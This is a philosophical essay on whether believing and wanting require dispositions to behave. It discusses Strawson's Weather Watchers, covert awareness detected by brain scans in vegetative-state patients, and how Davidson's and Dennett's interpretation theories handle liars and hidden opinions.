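If wanting snow isn't being disposed to bring it about, we need another account of what wanting it is. Strawson says that the only essential element in desire is wanting or liking something, and he calls this a tautology. He also makes the more substantial claim that desire is tied more closely to pleasure and displeasure than to action. On this view, Wendy wants snow partly because she would be pleased if it came. Roughley quotes him as suggesting that a reliable tendency to react with pleasure or displeasure may be sufficient for desire.

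The suggestion fits Strawson's general view of minds. *Mental Reality* defines a mental being, without reference to behavior, as one that has experience or is now equipped to have it. Strawson describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole that sorts circular shapes from square ones as they pass over it. We regard the same ability in people as mental, but for Strawson the machine has no mental abilities because it has no experience. The Weather Watchers, by contrast, have plenty of experience but no behavior. Strawson acknowledges that he is expounding an intuition about the importance of experience, not arguing for it.

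Döring and Eker object that someone may strongly desire to attend a close relative's funeral without being disposed to enjoy it, and they credit Smith with a similar point. They find it more plausible that desire disposes people to feel relief when they get what they wanted. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, instead hold that someone who desires something is disposed to feel attracted to the thought of its happening or averse to the thought of its not happening. The mourner can be drawn to the funeral, or hate the thought of missing it, without expecting to enjoy it. This seems a better version of Strawson's view, and it suits Wendy, who can feel drawn to the thought of snow while the sky is still clear.

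Roughley has a more general objection. Strawson warned philosophers not to assume that wanting must move every creature to act merely because it moves us. Roughley agrees, but thinks that for the same reason we shouldn't assume that wanting must bring every creature pleasure. He imagines the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. They still set standards for the weather and inwardly note whether it meets them.

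Following Anthony Kenny, Roughley takes the core of wanting to be an attitude expressible as "Let it be the case that p." Motivation and pleasure are typical symptoms of it. Human beings already have some wants without the pleasure. If you ask the office cleaners what they want and they say "to empty your rubbish bin," they don't mean that they enjoy emptying bins. Someone who takes cold showers for his health may want to take them and expect to dislike every one. People also want their children to flourish after their own deaths, when they won't be there to enjoy it.

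These examples show that someone can want a particular thing without taking any pleasure in it, but they don't show that a creature that had never felt anything about anything could have wants. The man in the cold shower wants to be healthy and presumably expects to enjoy it, and the cleaners want their wages. Roughley might answer that we also have wants that don't motivate us only against a background of wants that do, yet Strawson was willing to imagine that background away. That reply seems fair, and it is awkward for Strawson, because his only stated reason for not imagining pleasure away too is his "sense" that creatures without it would not desire anything.

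But the Disaffected Weather Watchers also make Roughley's own account harder to accept. He thinks a creature could still want something without the noticing, daydreaming, action or pleasure that usually go with wanting. Suppose one of these creatures thinks "Let it snow" and later registers whether it snowed. Another predicts "It will snow" and later registers whether it was right. If neither is moved, pleased, disappointed or surprised, it is hard to say why only the first wants something. Roughley concedes that we might not call what is left "wanting" in the everyday sense.

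### From desire to belief

Most of this debate is about desire, but Strawson gave the Weather Watchers beliefs too. Suppose Wendy believes it is going to rain, while Walter, who is watching a different patch of sky, believes it is going to stay dry. Neither has any dispositions to overt behavior, so their behavioral dispositions are the same. If they still differ in what they believe, then two creatures can have the same behavioral dispositions and different beliefs. That would refute even the weakest behaviorist claim, which Putnam's ordinary super-spartans did not refute.

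A neobehaviorist can reply that Wendy would take shelter if she could act and wanted to stay dry, whereas Walter would not. Strawson's limit on triggering conditions therefore matters as much for belief as for desire. The objection about connecting a new power to old attitudes also applies to belief. We know that Wendy would take shelter only because we have already said that she expects rain and have assumed that her beliefs and desires would control how she uses her new legs.

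Milligan's extra limit, which forbids us to change what the person finds desirable, works less well for belief than for desire, where he applies it. As Chisholm pointed out, a belief leads to different actions depending on what the believer wants. If Ines likes getting wet, and we may not ask what she would do if she wanted to stay dry, she may have no disposition to take an umbrella, however firmly she expects rain. Under this limit, ordinary people would have many beliefs without the expected dispositions to act, so the Weather Watchers would not be needed to show that such beliefs are possible.

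Döring and Eker's second defense has no counterpart for belief. They can say that Wendy merely wishes for snow, rather than desiring it, because she thinks that nothing she could do would help. But nobody supposes that people can believe only what they could do something about. Ines's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow is no less a belief because she can't affect the sunrise. Döring and Eker's argument even requires the Weather Watchers to have beliefs, since Wendy fails the test for desire only if she believes that her actions would be useless.

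Döring and Eker suggest that someone could argue that belief, unlike desire, necessarily involves dispositions to perform fairly sophisticated mental and linguistic acts. This would explain how a baby might want a ball without believing that playing ball is good. If belief does require such dispositions, Wendy can have beliefs only if she has dispositions to judge and assert things, and these could never show. A dispositionalist who, like Schwitzgebel, also counts inner responses that simply happen can do without these peculiar dispositions. Wendy can feel surprised when the clouds pass over, or have the thought of wet ground come to her, without doing anything.

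Roughley claims that belief can't be taken away from the Weather Watchers the way he takes away pleasure. To want it to be the case that it snows, a creature must have some conception of things being the case, and so must be able to compare how it wants the weather to be with how it believes it to be. If it lost the capacity to believe, it would lose its wants too. He thinks a creature might still have beliefs without wanting anything.

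Roughley's claim that wanting requires belief makes belief more basic than wanting, but it applies only to creatures that have wants. A rooted creature on the same planet, such as a plant, could still have neither beliefs nor wants. The claim also doesn't show that belief is independent of behavior. If someone proved that nothing can have beliefs without a disposition to act, the Weather Watchers would have no beliefs and therefore, by Roughley's claim, no wants.

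### What the story takes for granted

Strawson's story begins with creatures that believe and want things, rather than starting from a simpler description and showing that beliefs must result. A behaviorist may therefore complain, as Stout does about zombies, that the story assumes behaviorism is false. The essay from the Royal Institute of Philosophy also considers a reply from those who think zombies are possible, which is that they can work out their stories in any amount of detail without contradiction. Strawson's defenders could say the same about the Weather Watchers.

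Strawson's story is good evidence against logical behaviorism. If the meaning of the word "belief" implied something about behavior, people who understand the word ought to feel that something is wrong with his description, as they would with the description of a married bachelor. Few readers seem to feel this. The story is weaker evidence against the view that the connection with behavior belongs to the nature of belief and not to the meaning of the word. Before chemists had analyzed water, a storyteller could have described a sea of water containing no hydrogen without contradicting himself, yet such a sea is impossible because water is partly made of hydrogen.

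A critic of this second sort will ask what makes it true that Wendy's thoughts are about rain and snow. Strawson says that they are, but Weather Watchers can't report their thoughts. Putnam's scientists could check their decoding against honest speech. Scientists who scanned Wendy's brain would have only the weather to compare with her stream of inner states.

The weather would help investigators a good deal. If one state regularly occurs when Wendy sees snow and another when she sees rain, they have a reason to connect the first with snow and the second with rain. It would be much harder to find out which weather she likes. Suppose one kind of feeling usually follows snow and another usually follows rain. Animals that move normally seek the pleasant feeling and avoid the unpleasant one, but Wendy neither seeks nor avoids anything, and the weather doesn't show which feeling is pleasant. Her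 brain might resemble that of a creature that does move, but Strawson doesn't say that it does.

Strawson would answer that Wendy can feel the difference, whatever scientists can find out. That answer is reasonable if experience is what makes a creature a mental being, but a critic who doubts that experience is enough by itself will not accept it. The critic has less reason to object to Wendy's beliefs about the weather, because they don't depend on feeling alone. They also have regular causes outside her and regular effects on her other thoughts. If dark clouds cause a state in Wendy that leads her to expect wet ground, and she is surprised if the clouds blow over, it is hard to see what that state could be except the belief that it is going to rain. An interpreter who could observe only her behavior would have no evidence of such beliefs, but one who could use all the physical facts, as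 Lewis allowed, might have some.

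## Patients who are aware but cannot act

Weather Watchers are hypothetical, but some real patients show no outward sign of thinking and may still be thinking. After a severe brain injury, some patients come out of a coma into a vegetative state. They open and close their eyes and breathe unaided, but do nothing that looks purposeful. If they start to reach for objects or follow moving things with their eyes, doctors call them minimally conscious. Bayne (2017) asks why doctors distinguish these states by behavior alone if the aim is to capture differences in consciousness.

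Some patients do not respond to commands at the bedside, but their brains respond when someone gives them a mental task. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation. They detect it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, or with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp.

### Tennis in the scanner

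*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Adrian Owen and colleagues, 2006) reports the best-known case, a 23-year-old woman who had been in a traffic accident five months earlier. A recorded voice told her to imagine either playing tennis or walking from room to room in her house. She had thirty seconds for the task and then thirty seconds of rest, and the researchers repeated each task ten times.

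They also gave the tasks to twelve healthy volunteers. When the volunteers imagined tennis, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which is involved in movement. When they imagined their houses, it rose in other regions, including one that often responds when people find their way around. The patient's brain activity matched theirs. Drayson, in *Intentional action and the post-coma patient*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that this confirmed "beyond any doubt" that she was aware of herself and her surroundings.

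As with Putnam's V-waves, interpreting a patient's brain activity depends on cooperative people who can say what they were thinking, and on the patient's brain being similar enough to theirs.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words, whereas the patient's activity lasted the full thirty seconds and occurred in the regions used for the imagery. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity. This makes the automatic explanation less likely, but the volunteer test involved only one person, whose brain was undamaged.

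### From one patient to 353

Martin Monti and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 54 patients and reported in 2010 that five could control their brain activity at will. Four of the five were among the 23 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. But when doctors examined the five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and no voluntary behavior in the other two.

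One man who gave no answers at the bedside went on to answer questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his house for the other. The researchers asked him things they could check, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He got five of the six questions right, and the sixth produced no clear response. If his brain had been switching between the two patterns of activity at random, he would have had about a one in thirty-two chance of getting all five right.

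His answers are better evidence of belief than the woman's imagined tennis, because they suggest that he believed particular things about his family, while her scan suggests that she understood an instruction. The questions he was asked also didn't mention tennis or houses, so their wording can't have triggered the imagery directly.

The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), pooled data on 353 adults from six centers. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) followed commands on fMRI or EEG. However, 32 of the 60 were minimally conscious and showed some behavior, such as following things with their eyes. The other 28 were among 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, a rate of one in five. A 2026 article, *Can she hear me?*, gives a figure of "up to 1 in 4" for patients with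 such a diagnosis, which is a little high by this count. The rate also ranged from 2 to 45 percent between centers, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently, so the pooled figure can't be taken as the rate among such patients in general.

More recently, du Bois, Korik and Hodge (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, reported on 42 patients who imagined movements while wearing EEG equipment. A decoder identified the imagined movements better than chance in 73.8 percent of them, and nine in ten of those went on to yes-or-no questions. The 73.8 percent is not comparable with the earlier figure of 25 percent, because only 14 of the 42 patients had a diagnosis of unresponsiveness. Another 11 had locked-in syndrome, in which people are fully conscious but can often move only their eyes, so nobody doubted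 that they were aware. More surprisingly, the unresponsive patients did better on the questions than the minimally conscious ones, apparently because they were hearing familiar voices.

### What a negative result leaves open

A patient whose scan shows no response may still be aware. The six centers checked their methods in studies of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers each, and detected a response in 70 to 100 percent of the volunteers. Some methods therefore missed up to 30 percent of people who were awake and willing to help.

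The test missed far more of the patients. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 people who did follow commands or speak at the bedside, and only 43 (38 percent) responded on fMRI or EEG. Imagining tennis for half a minute, over and over, probably takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. Patients' alertness also fluctuates, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. If the test missed the same share of hidden command-followers, there would be nearly 160 of them among the 241, rather than the 60 it found. There is no way to know whether it did, because people who can squeeze a hand may differ in other ways from people who can't.

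A patient might also understand the instruction but not feel like imagining tennis, and the scan would look the same as if the patient had understood nothing.

The positive results are also open to question, because the fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than would be expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods measure different things. Both explanations are plausible, but such poor agreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any one patient's result.

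### Is there anything to check the scans against?

Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, argue that the scans had not shown mental activity of any kind. Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, but activity there doesn't show that someone is imagining tennis, because the same region responds when a person makes a movement, holds one back or watches someone else move. Some patients with damage to one side of the brain fail to notice an object when another appears on the opposite side, yet their visual areas respond strongly to the object they missed. An investigator who had only the scans would conclude that they had seen it.

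Owen and colleagues could answer that awareness is still the best explanation of their patient's scans. Nachev and Hacker reply that we can infer rain from wet grass because we know what usually wets grass, but we don't know how brain activity relates to thought in these patients. Studying healthy volunteers can't tell us, because how the patients differ from them is what is in doubt. To find out how often a test is wrong, we need an independent way to tell who is thinking, and they believe that for pain and thought this has to be behavior.

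This objection is close to the one Putnam answered with his example of cadmium in the sun, and it is stronger here because brain injury does change how brains work. But Nachev and Hacker accept that someone outwardly just like a brain-dead body could have normal powers of observation and thought. They deny only that the scans had identified such a person.

Surgery provides examples that don't depend on a scan. Patients often receive an anesthetic to make them unconscious and a second drug to paralyze their muscles. Drayson points out that if the anesthetic wears off first, a patient can be fully conscious but unable to communicate in any way, and can describe the experience afterwards. Such a patient may well have believed that the surgeon was cutting and that nobody had noticed she was awake. So some people have beliefs while temporarily showing no overt behavior. The scans are evidence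 that some people spend years in this condition.

Nachev and Hacker also say a scan could reveal more if a patient used brain activity as a code, much as Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had locked-in syndrome, dictated a book by blinking. They would credit Bauby with the same mind if he had used a scanner instead. But they think six correct answers to simple questions prove very little, since a simple computer program could do as well. They also imagine a patient who, like a keyboard with sticky keys, can only keep repeating the activity the last instruction called for until the next one comes.

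A patient like that might well produce the 2006 results. The man who answered questions this way is harder to explain, because what he had to imagine depended on facts about his own life. Comparing him to a program is also unfair, because a programmer would have to enter the name Alexander, whereas he presumably learned his father's name as everyone does and used it for years. The injury may have left only a fragment of this knowledge working, so his answers show that he had a few beliefs, but not that he had a normal mental life.

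### Imagining as a response

A defender of a behavior-based view might say that these patients do behave, but in an unusual way. Nachev and Hacker allow for this when they point out that people can speak through a synthesizer or gesture with an artificial hand. If a blink can mean "yes," perhaps a burst of activity in the supplementary motor area can too.

Such activity isn't overt behavior in the ordinary sense. If everything a machine can detect in the brain counted as behavior, the X-worlders' V-waves would count too. To exclude them, the defender must count only brain activity that a person produces on purpose to communicate, but this defines behavior by what someone intends.

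It is also uncertain whether the patients produce the activity on purpose. Drayson borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a Beethoven sonata may run through your head because you are trying to recall it, or it may come to you while you are trying to do something else. All the volunteers who imagined tennis in 2006 were trying to. To rule out involuntary imagery in the patient, researchers would need to scan people who picture a game of tennis without trying to, but anyone asked to picture one would be trying. Drayson also quotes Galen Strawson, who wrote in 2003 that even in imagination, having the content come to mind is "a kind of reflex response." If he is right, the images don't show that a patient is an agent.

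Whether the man who answered questions decided to imagine tennis matters less for belief. Suppose he didn't, and tennis simply came to mind when he heard the name Alexander, because he had linked tennis with "yes." He would still have taken the answer to be "yes."

Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, suggests that responsive patients resemble people with severe akinetic mutism, who can't form and keep intentions to act. He thinks the patients are probably conscious, but that the scans don't show that they are intentional agents. According to a commentary on his paper, *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, people with akinetic mutism can follow instructions and even answer questions. If someone like this believed that the building was on fire, she might lie still until somebody told her to get up. She would lack the most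 obvious disposition that goes with the belief, but would still be disposed to say "yes" if asked whether there was a fire.

According to The Psychologist, the neurologist Lionel Naccache asked why the 2006 patient would make no deliberate movements if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. Klein's suggestion partly answers this question, because if she couldn't form intentions, she wouldn't start any movements herself. But people with akinetic mutism can act when prompted, so it remains unclear why she didn't move when told to.

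Another patient could apparently try to move but not carry out the movement. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, studied a patient whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. When they asked the patient to try to move each hand, the EEG showed evidence of attempts. Milligan had this kind of person in mind when he said that paralyzed people keep their dispositions to act, because they would still try.

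### Using the past to settle the present

Suppose Ines has a car accident and lies in a hospital bed without responding to anyone. She still believes that her sister lives in Lisbon. On a behavior-based view, she could count as believing this because she used to say so, address letters there and book flights to visit. Nachev and Hacker seem to allow for this when they say that we can discuss a psychological state only if it has some link to the outside world, but "not necessarily a contemporaneous one."

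But the accident might have destroyed the belief. A second patient could have written the same letters and taken the same flights, and now have no thoughts. The two have the same past and neither moves now, so past behavior can't distinguish them. The defender has to add that whatever led Ines to write to Lisbon is still in place, which is a fact about her brain.

New beliefs raise a further problem. Ines hears drops against the window and comes to believe that it is raining. This belief has never led her to do anything. Her past may still help explain why the belief is about rain, since she formed her idea of rain while taking in washing and carrying umbrellas. But her past can't explain why she believes today that it is raining rather than dry.

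So the defender may appeal to what Ines would do instead of what she did. If she recovered, she would say that she had heard the rain. This appeal works well for the patient who wakes during surgery, because the drug will wear off in an hour or so and leave her beliefs as they were. It works less well for someone with severe brain damage, because a cure might restore beliefs as well as the power to express them. The patient with no thoughts would also talk about Lisbon if surgeons could rebuild the damaged parts of the brain as they were before. We can learn about present beliefs only by imagining a cure that adds none, and to pick out such a cure we must already know what the patient believes.

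Ines's response in a scanner avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on a cure. If she would imagine tennis when someone asked whether it was raining, and her house when someone asked whether it was dry, she has a present disposition that the patient with no thoughts lacks. Anyone willing to count this as a disposition to behave can accept her as a believer. But some patients may understand what they hear and be too tired or confused to keep up the imagery, so they would fail the test whenever they took it.

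Neither past behavior nor a brain scan can help show what Wendy the Weather Watcher believes, since she has never done anything and can't call up an image to answer a question. A child paralyzed from birth would be more like her than any of the patients in these studies, because the child would have no past behavior either. But the child might still try to move, and a researcher could look for those attempts, as Cruse and colleagues did with their patients.

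## Interpretation from behavior: Davidson and Dennett

The researchers who questioned a silent patient by asking him to imagine tennis already knew his language. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could find out what a person means and believes without knowing the person's language. In what he called radical interpretation, she has no dictionary or bilingual guide and can only listen to people speak, watch what they do, and see what is happening around them.

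Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is "all there is to learn." Byrne takes this to mean that no belief could be hidden from such an interpreter. People who hide their beliefs are therefore an obvious test of the theory.

### Solving for meaning and belief together

Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet." If the interpreter knew that he was saying what he believed, and that he believed it was raining, she could guess what the words mean. If she knew what the words mean, she could tell what he believes. At the start she knows neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe this as a circle, which Davidson breaks by holding one factor steady. The interpreter starts with the sentences Kurt holds true. Holding a sentence true is already a kind of belief, but Davidson thought she could recognize it before she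 knew what the sentence meant. Her reasoning then has three steps:

1. Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. After many such observations, she concludes that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them.
3. She infers that "Es regnet," said by a German speaker, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time.

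The third step replaces "hold true" with "is true." Her observations alone don't justify this, so she has to assume that Kurt and his neighbors are mostly right about the weather. This assumption is part of charity, the rule that an interpreter should take people to be largely rational and right about the world.

Davidson later divided charity into two principles. Under the Principle of Coherence, the interpreter looks for logic in what Kurt says, which helps her find his words for "and" and "not." Under the Principle of Correspondence, she assumes he is responding to whatever she would respond to in his place. Suppose a rabbit runs past and Kurt accepts a new sentence. The causes include the light reaching his eyes and the rabbit's birth, but she assumes he is talking about the rabbit because that is what she would have noticed.

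The radical interpreter also has to make sense of sentences whose truth she can't judge by observing the current scene, such as those about bachelors. She works these out from their links to sentences she already understands. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that she can't reach her goal with such limited data. But even if she could succeed with honest speakers, liars would be a further difficulty.

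### Assent and sincerity

The interpreter can't directly observe that Kurt holds a sentence true. She can only hear him say it, or see him nod when she says it, and a liar would do the same. W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson developed, had used such assent as his evidence. Davidson's evidence is instead that the speaker holds the sentence true, which nobody can do insincerely.

In a 1985 review, Jonathan Bennett accused Davidson of not examining the notion of intending to express a truth. He doubted that an interpreter who didn't yet understand any of a speaker's words could tell whether the speaker thought a sentence true, probable or merely desirable. Byrne asks why the interpreter may start with the sentences the speaker, Kurt, holds true if she may not start with his beliefs. The objection is especially serious when the speaker is a liar. If someone gives the interpreter a correct list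 of the sentences he holds true, she already knows which of his assertions are lies. If she has to make the list herself from what he says, she may include some of his lies.

Davidson argued that error must be the exception, because whatever normally causes people to accept a simple sentence determines what the sentence means. If Kurt's neighbors usually accepted "Es regnet" on dry days and rejected it on wet ones, the sentence would not mean that it was raining, so they would not be constantly wrong about rain. In basic cases, Davidson thought, a concept gets its content from the way people apply it, rather than being formed first and then matched to things.

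To lie about rain, a speaker needs a sentence that means it is raining, and the sentence has this meaning because people generally say it when they think it is raining. If they said it just as often in sunshine, an interpreter would have no reason to connect it with rain, and a liar could not fool anyone with it. So people must generally speak honestly for their shared words to have meaning, but this doesn't require every speaker to be mostly honest.

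### Lying about one thing, many things and everything

Boris secretly opposes Stalin's purges and lies only about them. The interpreter can learn his words for "neighbor," "arrest" and "guilty" from conversations in which he has no reason to lie, so she understands him when he says that the arrested neighbors were guilty. To find out whether he believes it, she can consider how the belief would fit with everything else she knows about him. If he was playing cards with those neighbors on the night of the alleged plot, it would be strange for him to think them guilty, but fear could explain why he says so. Once she recognizes the lie, she can also use it as evidence that he believes they were not guilty.

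Charity could also mislead the interpreter. Pavel sincerely supports the purges, but if she is too eager to find him right, she might decide that he is lying too. Charity requires only that she interpret people as mostly right, and it allows for mistakes she can explain. For the same reason, she can't use it to determine whether a particular false statement is a lie or a mistake. She has to work that out from what else Boris and Pavel do.

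Someone who lies about his money, health, family and politics gives an interpreter fewer honest conversations to learn from, so she may have to learn the language from his neighbors. Byrne points out that being able to learn it from someone is a weaker result than Davidson seems to need. Even if an interpreter can learn every language from at least one of its speakers, it doesn't follow that she can learn it from each of them.

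Once she knows the language, she can compare what the man says with what he does. He may say he is penniless and then buy a car. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson's view that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences." In later work, including essays in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson combined interpretation with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. The interpreter's basic evidence became the speaker's preference that one sentence rather than another be true. People can lie about their preferences too, but a lie is harder to maintain when every choice that supports it means giving something up.

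Suppose that Kurt always asserts the opposite of what he believes. He says "Es regnet" when he thinks it is dry, and "Es regnet nicht" when he thinks it is raining. An interpreter who has only his assertions and the weather as evidence will translate "Es regnet" as "it is dry" and consider him honest.

The interpreter also gets Kurt's longer sentences wrong. Kurt asserts "A und B" whenever he thinks that at least one of A and B is false. She has already reversed the meanings of A and B, so she takes him to be saying that at least one of the reversed sentences is true, and she translates "und" as "or." For the same reason, she translates "oder" as "and" and "all" as "some," but still translates "nicht" as "not." She thus interprets every lie Kurt tells as a sincere statement, and no further assertion of his can reveal her mistake.

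The way Kurt listens may still reveal how he understands the language. If he takes an umbrella when the radio announcer says "Es regnet," he understands the sentence as other Germans do. If everyone spoke as Kurt does, and their listeners understood them accordingly, the interpreter's translation would be correct and nobody would be lying. Davidson's reasoning therefore works for a whole community, though one person can lie about everything only if other people use the language honestly.

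### The intentional stance

Each of these liars might give himself away by what he does. Dennett makes the prediction of behavior the test of belief. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he first described systems whose behavior we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. For example, we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

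According to Dennett, a believer is anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. To believe that p is to be such a system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that p. We may choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. In his example, Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone and learns that the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, so she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone overhearing her can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. A Martian physicist could make the same prediction only by calculating the path of every vehicle along the way.

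When we take the intentional stance, we assume by default that people believe the truths that their experience has made available and that matter to their interests. We also assume that they want to survive, be comfortable and avoid pain. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. In one of Dennett's examples, a man says he didn't know a gun was loaded, although witnesses saw him awake and watching while someone loaded it. Hardly anyone will believe him. What people say is also behavior that we predict from the stance, and we should often expect them to lie.

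This is why Dennett's theory handles an ordinary deceiver well. Anna applauds the purges at meetings. If we suppose that she approves of them, we can predict the applause, but not that she will curse the radio in her kitchen, take bread to an arrested man's wife after dark, or fall silent when the caretaker passes. Each of these would need a separate explanation. If we suppose instead that she thinks the purges are wrong and wants to stay out of prison, we can predict all of this and the applause too. By Dennett's test, then, she believes the purges are wrong, though she denies it in public.

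### How much a clean record proves

Careful deceivers leave less evidence than Anna does. Suppose a man has always praised the purges, and an interpreter is considering whether he is sincere or concealing his disapproval. Suppose also that a concealer would slip, doing something no sincere supporter would do, on average once in 1,000 exchanges. If each exchange carries the same independent risk, the probability that a concealer gets through n exchanges without a slip is 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.37 for 1,000 exchanges and about 0.00005 for 10,000.

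On the sincere story, a clean record is certain. A thousand clean exchanges therefore favor sincerity by less than three to one, and an interpreter who started out thinking the two stories equally likely should still give concealment a probability of about 27 percent. Ten thousand clean exchanges favor sincerity by about 22,000 to one.

If the concealer slips only once in a million exchanges, he has a 0.99 probability of getting through 10,000 without a slip, so a clean record of that length is almost no evidence of sincerity. If he never slips, a clean record is certain whether he is sincere or concealing, and the interpreter's odds stay the same however long she watches. In practice she also doesn't know the slip rate of someone she has never caught. Slips may also cluster, for instance when he is drunk or frightened, in which case 10,000 sober exchanges are much weaker evidence than the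 calculation implies.

Byrne describes a man who looks at a cup in good light, says it is there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He may still think the cup is an illusion someone has arranged, and want to hide that he thinks so. Nothing he does rules this out, so the interpreter needs to know what he would have done in other circumstances.

That knowledge would be enough to identify Boris as a critic, because although he never slips, he would condemn the purges if he reached safety in Paris. Viktor also opposes the purges but would praise them under any circumstances, so the same knowledge would not reveal his opposition. We would predict the same behavior from him in every possible exchange whether we took him to be a critic or a supporter.

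### Choosing between equal predictions

Viktor lies awake thinking that the arrested neighbors were innocent, but the simplest explanation of his behavior is that he approves of the purges and says what he thinks. The correct explanation requires a contrary opinion, an overwhelming wish to hide it and a constant effort to work out what a loyal citizen would say, and it predicts no additional behavior.

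Charity might give the right verdict on Viktor, since the neighbors were innocent and he was well placed to know it. But a sincere supporter could have lived through the same events, drawn the opposite conclusion, and had the same dispositions as Viktor. An interpreter who relied on charity would have to call the supporter a secret critic too. Any rule that uses only their behavior and surroundings has to give the same verdict on both men, so it must be wrong about at least one.

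Dennett would say that, as in the case of Sam the art critic, there may be no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to Davidson. But Dennett thinks radically different interpretations have almost no practical importance for creatures as complex as human beings. He borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions that both make sense.

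This is reassuring about rival interpretations that fit by coincidence, but the two stories about Viktor are related. We can turn the sincere story into the concealment story by reversing his opinion and adding a wish always to act as if he held the original one. Like the reversed translation of Kurt's German, this works however long the record is, because we can make the same additions to both stories.

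Davidson criticized the Turing test because it doesn't let the interpreter observe enough of what is outside the machine. The introduction to *Problems of Rationality* explains that he thought she also had to see what in the shared world caused the machine's responses. That demand is reasonable when she doesn't know what a speaker's words are about, but meeting it doesn't help with Viktor, because she already understands every word he says.

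### X-worlders and Weather Watchers

An X-worlder talks honestly about politics and arithmetic, so an interpreter could learn most of what he believes. But he never mentions pain. If he burns his hand, Dennett's default rules suggest that it hurts and that he knows it does. Yet he still behaves like someone who feels no pain, and some people are in fact born unable to feel it. Avoiding hot stoves would not settle whether he feels pain, because a person who can't feel pain also has reason to avoid burns.

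If nothing could ever make the X-worlder confess, the simplest interpretation that predicts his behavior is that he feels no pain and doesn't believe he does. Davidson's interpreter could correct this interpretation only if someone told her that he silently holds "I am in agony" true, because nothing he does would reveal it.

Davidson's theory rules out the Weather Watchers. According to the introduction to *Problems of Rationality*, he held that a creature can think only if it has the concept of being wrong, and that only creatures that communicate with others can have this concept. Wendy the Weather Watcher has never communicated with anyone. Davidson also argued that if we consider one creature by itself, nothing settles whether it is responding to something at a distance or to something on its own skin. To settle this, a second creature has to respond both to the same thing and to the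 first creature. By this argument, nothing would make Wendy's thoughts about rain clouds rather than the light reaching her.

Byrne calls the conclusion "truly extraordinary." He says that if Davidson were right and nobody had ever overheard Byrne say "chair," there would be no answer to what Byrne meant by the word. Davidson can't reply that a listener would have understood Byrne, because the argument requires a second creature that actually exists. That reply wouldn't help in Wendy's case anyway, since she says nothing that anyone could overhear.

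Dennett has a different reason for excluding Wendy. He asks why the lectern in front of him isn't a believer, since we could say that it thinks it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Attributing beliefs about the rain to Wendy doesn't help us predict her outward behavior either, because she will do nothing whatever we say she believes. In a note, Dennett mentions marvelous, invulnerable beings with no use for communicating, predicting or observing, and says he can't see what would lead us to call them intelligent.

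The lectern is a fair comparison if only outward behavior counts. But nothing that happens inside the lectern depends on the sky, while Wendy expects wet ground when the clouds darken and feels surprised when they pass. If we say that she believes rain is coming, we can predict her surprise, which we couldn't do if we knew only that she never moves. Dennett could reply that nobody will ever observe her surprise. This explains why nobody would be led to call her a believer, but it doesn't follow that she isn't one.

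### The reply that there is no further fact

An interpretationist can accept all these verdicts and deny that any of them is a mistake. He or she may say that if no possible behavior could distinguish the two stories about Viktor, there is no further fact about which is true. The introduction to *Problems of Rationality* contains an argument for something close to this. Interpreters have to rely on their own standards, but this would make their conclusions merely subjective only if we had some other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like, and Davidson held that we have no such concept.

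Yet most people who have kept an opinion to themselves seem to have such a concept. They did not discover the opinion by interpreting their own behavior, and they would be surprised to hear that it existed only because they might one day express it. If the interpretationist is right, Viktor can lie awake convinced that his neighbors were innocent even though there is no fact about whether he believes it. The interpretationist may answer that silent thoughts don't settle what someone believes, since people like Sam can deceive themselves. But nothing in Viktor's thoughts or feelings suggests that he thinks the neighbors were guilty.

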